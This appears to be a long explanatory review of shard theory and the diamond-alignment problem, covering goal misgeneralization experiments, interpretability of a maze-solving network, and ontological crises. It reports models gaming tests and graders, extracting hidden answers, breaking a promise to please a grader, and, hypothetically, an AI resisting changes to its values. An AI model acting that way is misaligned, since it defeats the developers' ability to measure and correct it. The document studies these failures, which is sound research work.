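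Δwᵢ = η · r · (1 − p),

where η is the learning rate, r is the reward and p is the chance that the robot would have approached. Let η be 0.2. If the robot approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, both features gain 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1. If it also approaches a shiny decoy in the same batch of experience and gets a reward of −1, "shiny" loses 0.1 and "diamond" loses nothing. After both approaches, "diamond" has gained 0.1 and "shiny" is back where it started.

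Turner also suggests looking inside the network to find out which features a diamond activates, then designing decoys that share all of them except the diamond concept itself. The trainers could put a label saying "diamond" under the real stones to activate that concept more strongly.

He wants all this to happen before the AI knows it is in training. An AI that loved shiny things and understood its situation might avoid the sapphires to stop the trainers from changing what it wants. An AI early in training can't do that, so the rewards act on whatever it really responds to.

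An AI can learn from decoys only the distinctions it can perceive. If cubic zirconia and diamond look identical to its cameras, it has no way to approach one and avoid the other. Ana can't tell them apart in a jeweller's shop either, so she relies on experts. Turner's robot would need an equivalent, such as an instrument that tests the stone.

### Why Turner doesn't define diamond

The trainers never tell the AI how pure a diamond must be or which arrangements of atoms count. Turner thinks they don't need to, because the AI's rule refers to a concept it already has. The more strongly something activates that concept, the more strongly the AI tends to approach it. The AI is therefore drawn to typical diamonds, and can keep making them without deciding whether a diamond of carbon-14 would count. Turner also argues that an exact definition can't be necessary, because some people come to value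 diamonds although nothing in their brains or upbringing supplied one.

This seems right for an AI that only has to make a lot of diamonds, but it wouldn't be enough for one that maximised the total activation of its diamond concept. Suppose a typical diamond activates the concept at a strength of 1 and takes 10 units of energy to make, while some doubtful crystal activates it at 0.9 and takes 5. With 1,000 units of energy, the AI could make 100 diamonds, for a total of 100, or 200 doubtful crystals, for a total of 180. A maximiser would make the crystals, so the exact boundary of the concept would matter very much.

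Turner nevertheless moves his AI partway towards maximising. The trainers let it choose between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, penalising the first choice and rewarding the second. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the AI learns to care about the expected number. No human mechanism obviously corresponds to this step, and people often prefer the certain option in such choices. Turner notes that this training might also teach the AI to care a little about reward itself.

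### Harder tasks

The trainers now set increasingly difficult tasks. The AI starts by walking to a diamond, and later has to win simulated chess games and find its way through real mazes. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. The AI keeps its memories from one task to the next, so its training is more like one continuous life than a series of separate tests.

When the AI finishes a maze, the reward strengthens both its maze-solving skills and the desire for diamonds that led it through. If it completes a hundred mazes, a hundred chess games and a hundred walks, the rewards strengthen each skill a hundred times and the desire three hundred times. Turner therefore expects the desire for diamonds to become its main motive in most situations. The baby's juice shard grew in the same way.

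As the AI learns more, it may form new concepts that predict the world better than "diamond" does. Turner thinks the old concept will keep its influence because it already leads the AI to the rewards, so training would do little to strengthen a new one. Kamin's rats learned little about the added light for a similar reason.

One commenter doubted that this would hold in very large networks. Each training step changes such a network's connections only slightly, so what it learns first may have less effect on what it learns later. Training might instead strengthen every concept that fits the rewards, not just the one learned first. The commenter thought it too good to be true that the quirks of network training would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner answered that this was no reason for the plan to fail, especially if human learning has the same useful quirks. Experiments are needed to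 find out whether it does and whether large networks share them.

### Protecting its own values

The AI keeps learning to predict what it will see next, which depends partly on its own decisions, so it has to learn about itself. Turner compares this with a man who wants pretzels only when he is near them. If he doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he can walk past a bag of them and leave the house without eating any.

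Eventually the AI understands how training changes it. If diamonds are still its main motive, it will reject any change that would make it care less about them, because it can predict that the change would lead to fewer diamonds. A person protects her values in much the same way when she refuses heroin because of what it might do to her. Unlike her, the AI can try a change on a copy of itself first, and it can go back to an earlier version if the change turns out badly.

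The AI must also resolve conflicts among its desires. For example, it might stop to look at some nearby diamonds and miss a chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. It could have acquired the hundred first and admired the nearby ones afterwards, so it has a reason to make its desires more consistent. In Turner's story, its desires eventually settle into a stable utility function in which diamonds matter most, alongside power, games, reward and a little human approval.

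This last stage assumes that the desire for diamonds governs the AI's decisions when it starts to control its own development. Turner listed this assumption among his open questions. He also worried about an ontological shift in the AI's view of itself. It may think it is a robot standing next to a diamond, then discover that it is a program running on many computers in different places. It is unclear what "near a diamond" would mean to it after that.

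### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of MIRI replied the same month, and Turner answered him point by point.

Soares thought that training focused on diamonds would produce only a dim robot that steers towards them. Making it intelligent would require training it on problems that demand thought, and the rewards would then strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner pointed out that his curriculum already contained such problems, and said he didn't mind if the AI also came to value understanding. He suggested that it could pick up human skills by imitation and then learn to combine them better than people do, though he admitted his method would need a lot of experience. Turner seems to be right about intelligence, because putting a diamond at the end of a chess game shouldn't stop an AI from learning chess. But he and Soares agree that the AI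 would acquire other goals too.

Soares also expected the AI to learn to value proxies for diamonds. It might come to care about glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. Turner asked why it would care about these *instead of* diamonds and not *as well as* diamonds. He agreed that proxies were one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, but thought fairly simple measures would probably prevent this. Neither had experimental evidence, and decoys that work against glitter might not work against proxies that nobody thought to test.

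Wentworth made this worry more precise in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. A convincing fake will sometimes fool the trainers into rewarding the AI for approaching it. The concept "looks like a diamond to people" would then predict the rewards better than "diamond". Suppose the two concepts agree on 990 of 1,000 objects and the other ten are fakes, eight of which fool the trainers. "Diamond" correctly predicts the reward 992 times and "looks like a diamond" 998 times.

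How much this matters depends on how training divides influence between the two concepts. If influence is proportional to the number of correct predictions, they end up with almost equal influence. If each correct prediction doubles a concept's influence, "looks like a diamond" ends up with 2⁶ = 64 times as much, or more than 98% of the total. Wentworth expected something like the second case, although he later said his argument didn't depend on the exact form of the rule. Turner thought a few mistakes would weaken the desire for diamonds only slightly. Pope expected the AI to acquire many overlapping ideas of diamond, and perhaps to prefer cut stones to rough ones.

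Wentworth's objection is less serious for diamonds than for human values. The trainers choose the objects and can test every stone, so they could make very few mistakes, as Wentworth partly conceded. They have no comparable test for whether an action was kind.

Wentworth also noticed that nothing in the plan rewards the AI for making diamonds. An AI that wanted to be near diamonds might just collect them, or even dislike diamonds that were far away. Copying a child's attachment to her blanket has the same weakness. Wentworth recommended rewarding the AI whenever more diamond came to exist. Turner accepted that the trainers could do this, but expected the AI to start making diamonds anyway. He said he would like to see Dyson swarms, vast fleets of satellites that collect a star's energy, although nobody had ever rewarded him for building one. Wentworth's change still looks like a clear improvement.

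The dispute about reflection is harder to settle. Soares argued that an AI's final values would depend heavily on how it resolved its internal conflicts. He observed that people who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one might still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this about himself might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those in front of him. People also don't always side with their strongest feeling. A man who loves mocking his opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it may conclude that the mocking is wrong.

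Turner agreed that the process was sensitive and said it needed a mathematical theory. But he still expected the AI to keep wanting diamonds, because an AI that judges plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce will not choose to become one that produces none.

That argument works if diamonds dominate the AI's decisions. But suppose they have 40% of the influence and three other goals have 20% each. A plan that completely satisfies the other three and produces no diamonds would get 60% support, while a plan that produces only diamonds would get 40%. Turner expects the AI to find compromises, such as making diamonds from the materials best suited to them and using the rest for its other goals. One commenter thought that the goals most closely tied to planning, such as gaining power or doing science, would have the most influence because they would drive the AI's reflection. Turner has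 given a good reason why an AI ruled by a desire for diamonds would stay that way, but he hasn't shown that his training would produce one.

Finally, Soares objected that Turner had changed the puzzle. The original task was to build a machine that reliably optimises one simple thing, because anyone who could do that would have learned how to direct a mind towards a chosen goal. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve that puzzle. He thinks a pure diamond maximiser is "anti-natural", meaning that learning tends to produce minds with many values, and that the puzzle was a poor first step. He compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning to recognise images, which was useful even though the people who gave it couldn't say how the resulting networks would work.

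Soares is right that the original puzzle remains unsolved. But no human is a pure diamond maximiser, so human attachment could never have shown how to build one. At most, it could support Turner's weaker aim.

### How many choices does the story leave open?

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner thought that plans like Turner's sound more complete than they are. His *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (January 2023) originally used the word "magic" for the steps nobody yet knows how to carry out. Turner complained that readers would think shard theory needed miracles, and Steiner changed the title.

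One such step is choosing the tasks. If they are too simple, the AI can succeed without learning to care about the intended thing. If they get hard too quickly, it may fail altogether or pick up habits that help only a little. Steiner gives the example of a beginner who plays chess only against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner will learn to trade pieces but never learn to win.

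Steiner also asks when the AI should start to protect its values. If it starts too early, it will preserve crude goals such as "go to shiny things", but if it starts too late, it may already have learned to exploit mistakes in its rewards. Turner's story simply assumes that the AI begins to reflect at the right time.

Turner replied that he had already listed many of these questions, and that the plan might work with almost any sensible choices. Steiner asked how anyone could know that in advance. If there are ten independent choices and the trainers have an 80% chance of getting each one right, their chance of getting them all right is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰). If most choices work equally well, the odds are far better. Turner distinguished between a plan that will work and one that people have good reason to trust, and he claimed only that his might work.

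Steiner was mainly discussing how to train an AI to learn human values, which also requires deciding whose values to teach and how to reward the AI in moral dilemmas. Training an AI to want diamonds doesn't raise those questions, but the difficulty of the tasks and the timing of reflection matter just as much. Steiner suggested studying both factors in video games and simulated robots, where researchers can vary the training and see which goals result.

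### Does caring about real things come almost free?

In the 2022 discussion of shard theory, one participant suggested that an agent that plans with a world model would come to care about real objects almost automatically, because the outcomes it imagines contain objects as well as sensations, but Turner was doubtful.

The suggestion had some support from Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, which discusses agents that can use a "delusion box", a device that lets them alter their own observations. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown that reward-seeking agents will choose to use it. In a 2012 paper, Hibbard gave examples of agents that won't, because their utility functions apply to their models of the world. He thinks he avoids methamphetamine because his own motives also concern the world as he models it.

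Turner uses a similar argument in his story to explain why the AI wouldn't look for whatever activates its diamond concept most strongly, which might be some strange pattern and not a diamond at all. He says that he wouldn't adopt a plan whose only merit was to convince him that he was with his friends. He judges the plan by what he predicts would happen, which is that he would end up daydreaming alone.

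But Hibbard's agents, like the one that preferred ten gems to a hundred fakes, start with goals that somebody has defined over their world models. An agent trained by reward has to acquire its goals. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that such an agent, if it plans ahead, generally won't be trying to maximise its reward signal. It may instead come to want whatever it noticed just before the reward arrived.

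In the case of the woman who wanted an apricot on a plate, the machine could come to care about the apricot, her smile or the button she pressed. All three are real objects in the machine's world model. A planning agent may therefore come to care about something real with little help. Getting it to care about apricots or diamonds in particular would still take the decoys and most of the other steps in Turner's story.

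### How developers train AI now

In 2022, Turner already thought language models were a more likely route to very capable AI than the robot in his story. Developers have since mostly taken that route, and they train their models in roughly the order he described. They pretrain a large network, teach it to imitate good examples, and then use reinforcement learning on increasingly difficult tasks, though they reward very different things than his story does.

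| Stage | Turner's story | Typical language model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Varied data with extra diamonds | Mostly text and code, often with images |
| Imitation | People moving towards diamonds | Examples of good answers and finished tasks |
| Reward | For approaching diamonds | For answers that judges prefer or that pass automatic checks |
| Common to all rewards | A diamond | Usually just a good score |
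| Experience | One continuous life | Mostly separate conversations and tasks |

The first two stages give Turner's story some support. Language models learn many human concepts before anyone rewards them, as he assumed, and later training can build on those concepts. Some developers describe the character they want a model to have and train the model to fit that description, which works only if the model already understands it.

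The rewards don't repeatedly single out one kind of object, however. If Turner is right that training most strengthens whatever the rewarded occasions have in common, a model rewarded for passing tests might come to care about helping the user, writing working code, or the test result itself. Developers rarely have decoys that separate these goals as clearly as a sapphire separates wanting diamonds from wanting gems in general.

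Current models also undermine his assumption that the AI knows nothing about its training when the trainers first shape its desires, and so can't pretend. Before it receives its first reward, a language model has usually read a great deal about how developers train such models. It may not apply this knowledge to its own situation, but developers can no longer assume that it knows nothing about training.

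## What have trained AI systems turned out to pursue?

Turner's diamond robot was imaginary, but researchers have trained much simpler agents to fetch coins and cheese. During training, the intended object always coincides with a proxy, such as a particular location. The researchers then separate the two and see which one the agent goes for.

### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran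 to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, because the coin is often in the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained like Langosco's got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive and so ran into more coins.

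The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it kept going. But the agent also had a "critic", a part that learned to predict future reward, and the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent went through the wall. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chose the moves had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

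When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. An agent that always ran to the end would still have succeeded in the other 98% of levels, and by luck in about 55% of the altered ones, so it would have earned about 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55 = 99.1% of the available reward. The loss of less than 1% of the reward was apparently enough to change what the agent pursued.

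This suggests that Turner's decoys could work, and it fits the example of the baby, who needed occasions when her caregiver came without the blanket. It is also a reason to take Wentworth's objection seriously, because his eight convincing fakes among a thousand objects would affect about the same share of the rewards and might be just as effective at training an agent to pursue "looks like a diamond".

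How much variation in training an agent needs to learn the intended goal seems to depend on the task. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere. Agents needed more variation in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, and made the region where it could appear progressively larger. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

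Varying position can't help if two visible features always appear together. Another of Langosco's agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training made this a mistake, because "yellow thing" and "diagonal line" fitted the rewards equally well, just as "gem" and "carbon" both fit the stone that Ana's mother pointed to.

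An agent can also come to treat a means as a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it used keys to open chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had.

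### Inside a maze-solving network

In these experiments, researchers infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. But in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco's group had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares.

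Mini and colleagues ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They could predict which way it would go from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent with a single fixed goal of reaching cheese would have no reason to respond to straight-line distance, which ignores walls. The result looks more like two shards, one for cheese and one for the corner, with the cheese shard becoming active when cheese is nearby.

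Mini and colleagues found 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through the network. They picked out by eye 11 channels in which the high numbers followed the cheese around the maze. To test whether the network used these numbers, they replaced them with numbers recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

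They then tried controlling the network directly by changing a single number in one channel to 5.5, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The network often went to the corresponding spot in the maze and ignored the real cheese. On a measure of how readily it took the path to a chosen square, changing one channel scored 0.647 on average and changing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. It was also harder to send the network to squares far from the route to the top right-hand corner.

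In another experiment, they recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference from its activity as it ran. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, often behaving as if there were none. Adding the difference instead had no effect.

The cheese signal is a simple example of grounding. Cheese in the maze causes it, and it helps steer the network towards cheese. But these edits are more like giving the network a false belief about where the cheese is than changing its goal. A person would also walk to an empty cupboard if she believed the biscuits were there.

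The experiment also suggests that an engineer can get round information inaccessibility by looking for the concept after training. Mini and colleagues could do this by eye because they could see where the cheese was in every maze. Their search still evidently missed some of what tracked the cheese, and it would be harder to find everything a large model uses to represent diamonds.

### Goals that outlast their training

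Turner expected an early desire for diamonds to survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested a similar idea in 108 small networks. Each network learned to search a maze for an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and most then learned to find a second object. Brown and Young then offered each network 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, 100 times per pair.

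The networks' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each network and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B is

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

For example, if A's score is one point higher, the network should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training hadn't required this, because the networks had only learned to find one object at a time.

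Features of the first goal kept some of their attraction after the second stage of training, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the network learned to value the second object's new feature much less. This closely resembles what happened with Kamin's rats and the added light. The result supports Turner's prediction, but only in small networks, and the commenter's doubt was about very large ones.

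These networks usually followed shape over colour, whereas Langosco's agent had followed colour, choosing the yellow gem over the red line. So even for coloured shapes in a maze, it is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow.

### Large models that cheat

Developers who train a large language model to write code want working programs, but they usually reward a proxy, which is whether the code passes a test. The model can sometimes pass without writing a working program, for example by changing the test. This is a form of reward hacking, like the robotic gripper's trick with the camera.

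METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too much for its ability to be measured reliably. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended greatly on how METR treated cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

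| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, though it notes that the wording of the instructions can also affect how much a model cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in its August 2026 report that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face were trying to learn how their scorer worked.

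Rates of cheating vary widely between models and tests, so no single figure is very informative. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without the same reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time, and calls this suggestive. In a later comparison by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

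CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, produced even higher rates. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, the researchers hid a file containing the answer in each task, and models tried to use it in 48.2% to 81.5% of cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 5% of games but in every task that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions. The instructions didn't expressly forbid using the file, so a model might have thought it was allowed. That explanation doesn't fit a Claude Opus model that failed seven times to design a protein and then found another agent's results. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, and then opened the file.

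Two Anthropic studies looked at what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on reward hacking in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its actual models. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in situations unlike their training. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it no longer means defying the developers. Even then, the habit can spread in unwanted ways.

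The second study found a narrower effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that in August 2026 Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated readily, but it behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tasks that didn't involve hacking or grading. For instance, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that the researchers designed the study to produce such behaviour, so it doesn't show how models normally act.

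### Do these models want high scores?

A model that changes a test might be pursuing a high score. It might instead be trying to finish the task but misunderstand what counts as finishing it. Or it might have neither goal, only habits that earned rewards in training. These explanations predict different behavior when the model's beliefs about its grader change.

| Explanation | The model learns that the grader wants something different from the user | There is no grader |
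|---|---|---|
| It wants a high score | It follows the grader | It has no score to pursue |
| It wants to finish the task | It follows the user | It works as before |
| It has learned habits | It carries on as before | It cheats if the task resembles its training |

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one row. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models guess and check because training rewards only the final answer. Guessing then gets more reward than giving up, and a lucky guess gets as much as a proper derivation. That could produce a habit just as easily as a desire. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models often played several games before they found a way to cheat, then almost always cheated again. Two others never cheated in that set-up. *Breaking Bad* (2026) attributes reward hacking to internal activity associated with things "going badly". If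 so, some cheating may be closer to a response to failure than to a constant search for points.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the first column of the table directly. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The documents never showed a model following either preference. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

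R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f),

where R is how often the model used style f. A positive difference means that the model sided with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because a model that wanted to please users might assume that they liked whatever the grader liked.

They first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model slightly favouring the grader. They think training had not fully changed that model's original leanings.

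They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

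| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership was said to prefer the opposite. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Neither a fixed habit of cheating nor a simple desire to finish tasks easily explains this growth. Models that other researchers had trained to cheat were also more influenced by the grader's preferences. In one test of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

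This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it predicts will score well. It doesn't show that the model pursues the score for its own sake. A model might seek high scores to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues' measure would count that model as reward-seeking too. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The company's released models have had safety training, which may or may not remove the tendency.

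Some models may also respond to graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is roughly like subtracting the cheese signal, and it suggests that the model was using its representation of the grader, as the maze network was using its representation of the cheese.

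A model that seeks its grader's approval is still, in a sense, pursuing something outside itself, because the grader is a real program running on a computer. Such a model would be evidence against the view that training on reward can only produce goals about an agent's own sensations, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted an AI that pursues diamonds.

### Referring to diamonds and wanting them

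Some philosophers doubt that a language model can refer to diamonds, since it may have learned about them only from text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may not matter. The text traces back to people who dealt with actual things, and on the externalist view of Putnam and Kripke, that history may be enough for the model's words to refer. Putnam could refer to elms by relying on other people, so perhaps a model can refer to diamonds by relying on the jewellers whose writing it learned from.

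But in Kripke's account, each new speaker must also intend to use a name as others had. Whether a language model intends anything is at least as controversial as whether its words refer. A parrot that says "diamond" picked up the word from people who meant diamonds, but few would say that the parrot is referring to them.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a model uses to represent words could be about things in the world and not just about other vectors. According to the summary in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and think the most important is a connection to the thing referred to. They argue that some models trained only on text can have this connection because of their causal history. Further training on people's judgements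 of their answers can strengthen it, though a model may not need such training in limited areas.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such models understand language, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* examines what this kind of grounding achieves. It would be useful for ontology identification. If a model's concept of diamond really is about diamonds, engineers have something to attach a goal to and don't have to define diamond in terms of carbon atoms.

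But they would still have to attach it. The maze network represented the cheese but sometimes went to the corner instead. A more worrying example comes from a transcript of the late version of o3, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a vivid case. The model's reasoning included that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and that the grader would fail an honest refusal. The model then made the promise and broke it. It had the concept of honesty and could identify who wanted it to be honest, but it acted on its prediction of what the grader wanted.

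A model trained to look after diamonds could fail in the same way even if it described them perfectly. Engineers could test for this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They could convince one copy of the model that its grader counts real stones and another that it counts certificates, then give each a chance to forge a certificate. A model that pursued diamonds would have no reason to forge one in either case.

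## Would human-style grounding survive much greater knowledge and power?

An AI that refused to forge a certificate today might still lose interest in diamonds later, if it learned something that changed its whole idea of matter or gained powers it never had in training. People have been through milder versions of both changes, and how they coped is the main evidence on whether a human-style attachment would last in a far more capable mind.

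### Ontological shifts that people have lived through

Losing religious faith is the standard human example of an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* describes a believer who stops believing in God. Her goals become obsolete or even nonsensical, and she has to rebuild her preferences. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) imagines a devout Christian who helps the poor because of her faith. After losing it, she may still want to help them, but she needs a new reason, such as common decency.

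Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubted that losing religious faith is much of an ontological crisis. In *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), he pointed out that a believer's world contains gods, herself, other people and inanimate matter, and that only the gods disappear when she loses her faith. Replacing all of these with microscopic particles would be a far bigger change.

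Dai is right about the ontology, but one commenter's argument suggests that even this small change could transform her behaviour. Suppose she always does whatever is least likely to displease God, and considers her other preferences only to break exact ties. Exact ties are very rare, so those preferences have hardly ever affected what she does. Once God is removed from her ontology, all her choices depend on them.

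Pärnpuu argues that ontological shifts vary too much to treat as a single problem. Some only change the scale of the description, and a "bridge law" can then connect the old terms to the new ones. For example, the average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules is (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Someone who wants a warm room can keep wanting it, because the formula gives the molecular motion that corresponds to each temperature.

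Pain has no such formula, because it can take many physical forms. A chimpanzee's brain differs from a person's, and even two people with the same burn will have different brain activity. More observation can help identify pain, since burned people react in similar ways, but behaviour is an unreliable guide to what someone feels.

Pärnpuu thinks the hardest shifts are those in which the old and new terms are incommensurable, meaning they have no logical connection. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought this was true of Newton's and Einstein's theories. Both predict the motion of the planets very well, but "mass" has a different meaning in each. Pärnpuu also discusses goals that rest on a false belief, such as ending disease by killing witches.

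The table applies these distinctions to some shifts that people have been through. The entries for free will and the self are debatable.

| Shift | Type of change | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| From solid matter to atoms | Scale | Almost nothing |
| From pain to brain activity | One thing in many physical forms | Which animals can suffer |
| From uncaused choices to physical causes | Perhaps incommensurable terms | Whether anyone deserves blame |
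| From a lasting self to a series of connected mental states | Perhaps incommensurable terms | How much to care about their own future |
| From souls to brains | The object doesn't exist | What to value instead, if anything |

People coped easily with the discovery of atoms because a bridge law linked their old concepts to the new ones. *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers on AI usually pick examples where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Success with those examples is weak evidence that people could resolve harder ones.

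The evidence on free will is mildly encouraging. Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments that tried to weaken people's belief in free will, and found little evidence that weakening it changes what people do, although Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler had reported in 2008 that people cheated more after reading a passage that denied free will. But reading a short passage is a much weaker test of people's values than an ontological crisis would be.

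Beliefs about the self have had less predictable effects. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that after he stopped believing in a separate, lasting self, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. Shaun Nichols and colleagues expected to find something similar among Tibetan Buddhist monks, whose tradition denies that such a self exists. But the monks feared death more than any other group in the study, and were less willing to give up some of their own life to extend a stranger's. Some of them may not have fully absorbed the doctrine. Still, people can apparently accept much the same view of the self and end up with very different concerns.

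A mother who stops believing in souls usually loves her son as much as before, presumably because she loved him and not his soul. A missionary who stops believing in souls after spending his life trying to save them has a harder problem, because he now believes that what he was trying to save never existed.

### Do people translate their values or keep the old picture?

In the 2022 discussion of Turner's post about genes, Pope said that learning about quantum physics, evolution or neuroscience doesn't make a person's morality collapse. Dai had offered an unflattering explanation for this ten years earlier.

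Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's world model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours, and its utility function applies to those objects. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function has no objects left to score, and the program crashes. Dai thinks people avoid this only because they never replace their model. They keep thinking in terms of people and things, and add a few rules for using physics when they need it. A doctor can relieve a patient's pain, for example, without deciding which movements of particles count as pain.

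Pope gave a similar explanation. He said that people seldom think of one another as heaps of cells because it is hardly ever useful. If so, the calm with which people learned physics is little evidence of how a mind would react if it really did replace its old concepts, since nobody has ever had to love their mother while thinking of her only as a list of particles.

But Pope also thought that people's values learn to carry over from one ontology to another long before anyone tells them about cells. This seems to be the best human evidence. A baby at first recognises her caregiver by a hairline and a voice. Later she understands that the caregiver still exists in the next room, and later still that the caregiver has thoughts of her own. These are real changes in the child's basic concepts, and her attachment survives them. However, the caregiver keeps comforting her as she learns, so rewards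 can attach the desire to each new concept as it forms. A machine that discovered a new physics after its training had ended would not have such rewards.

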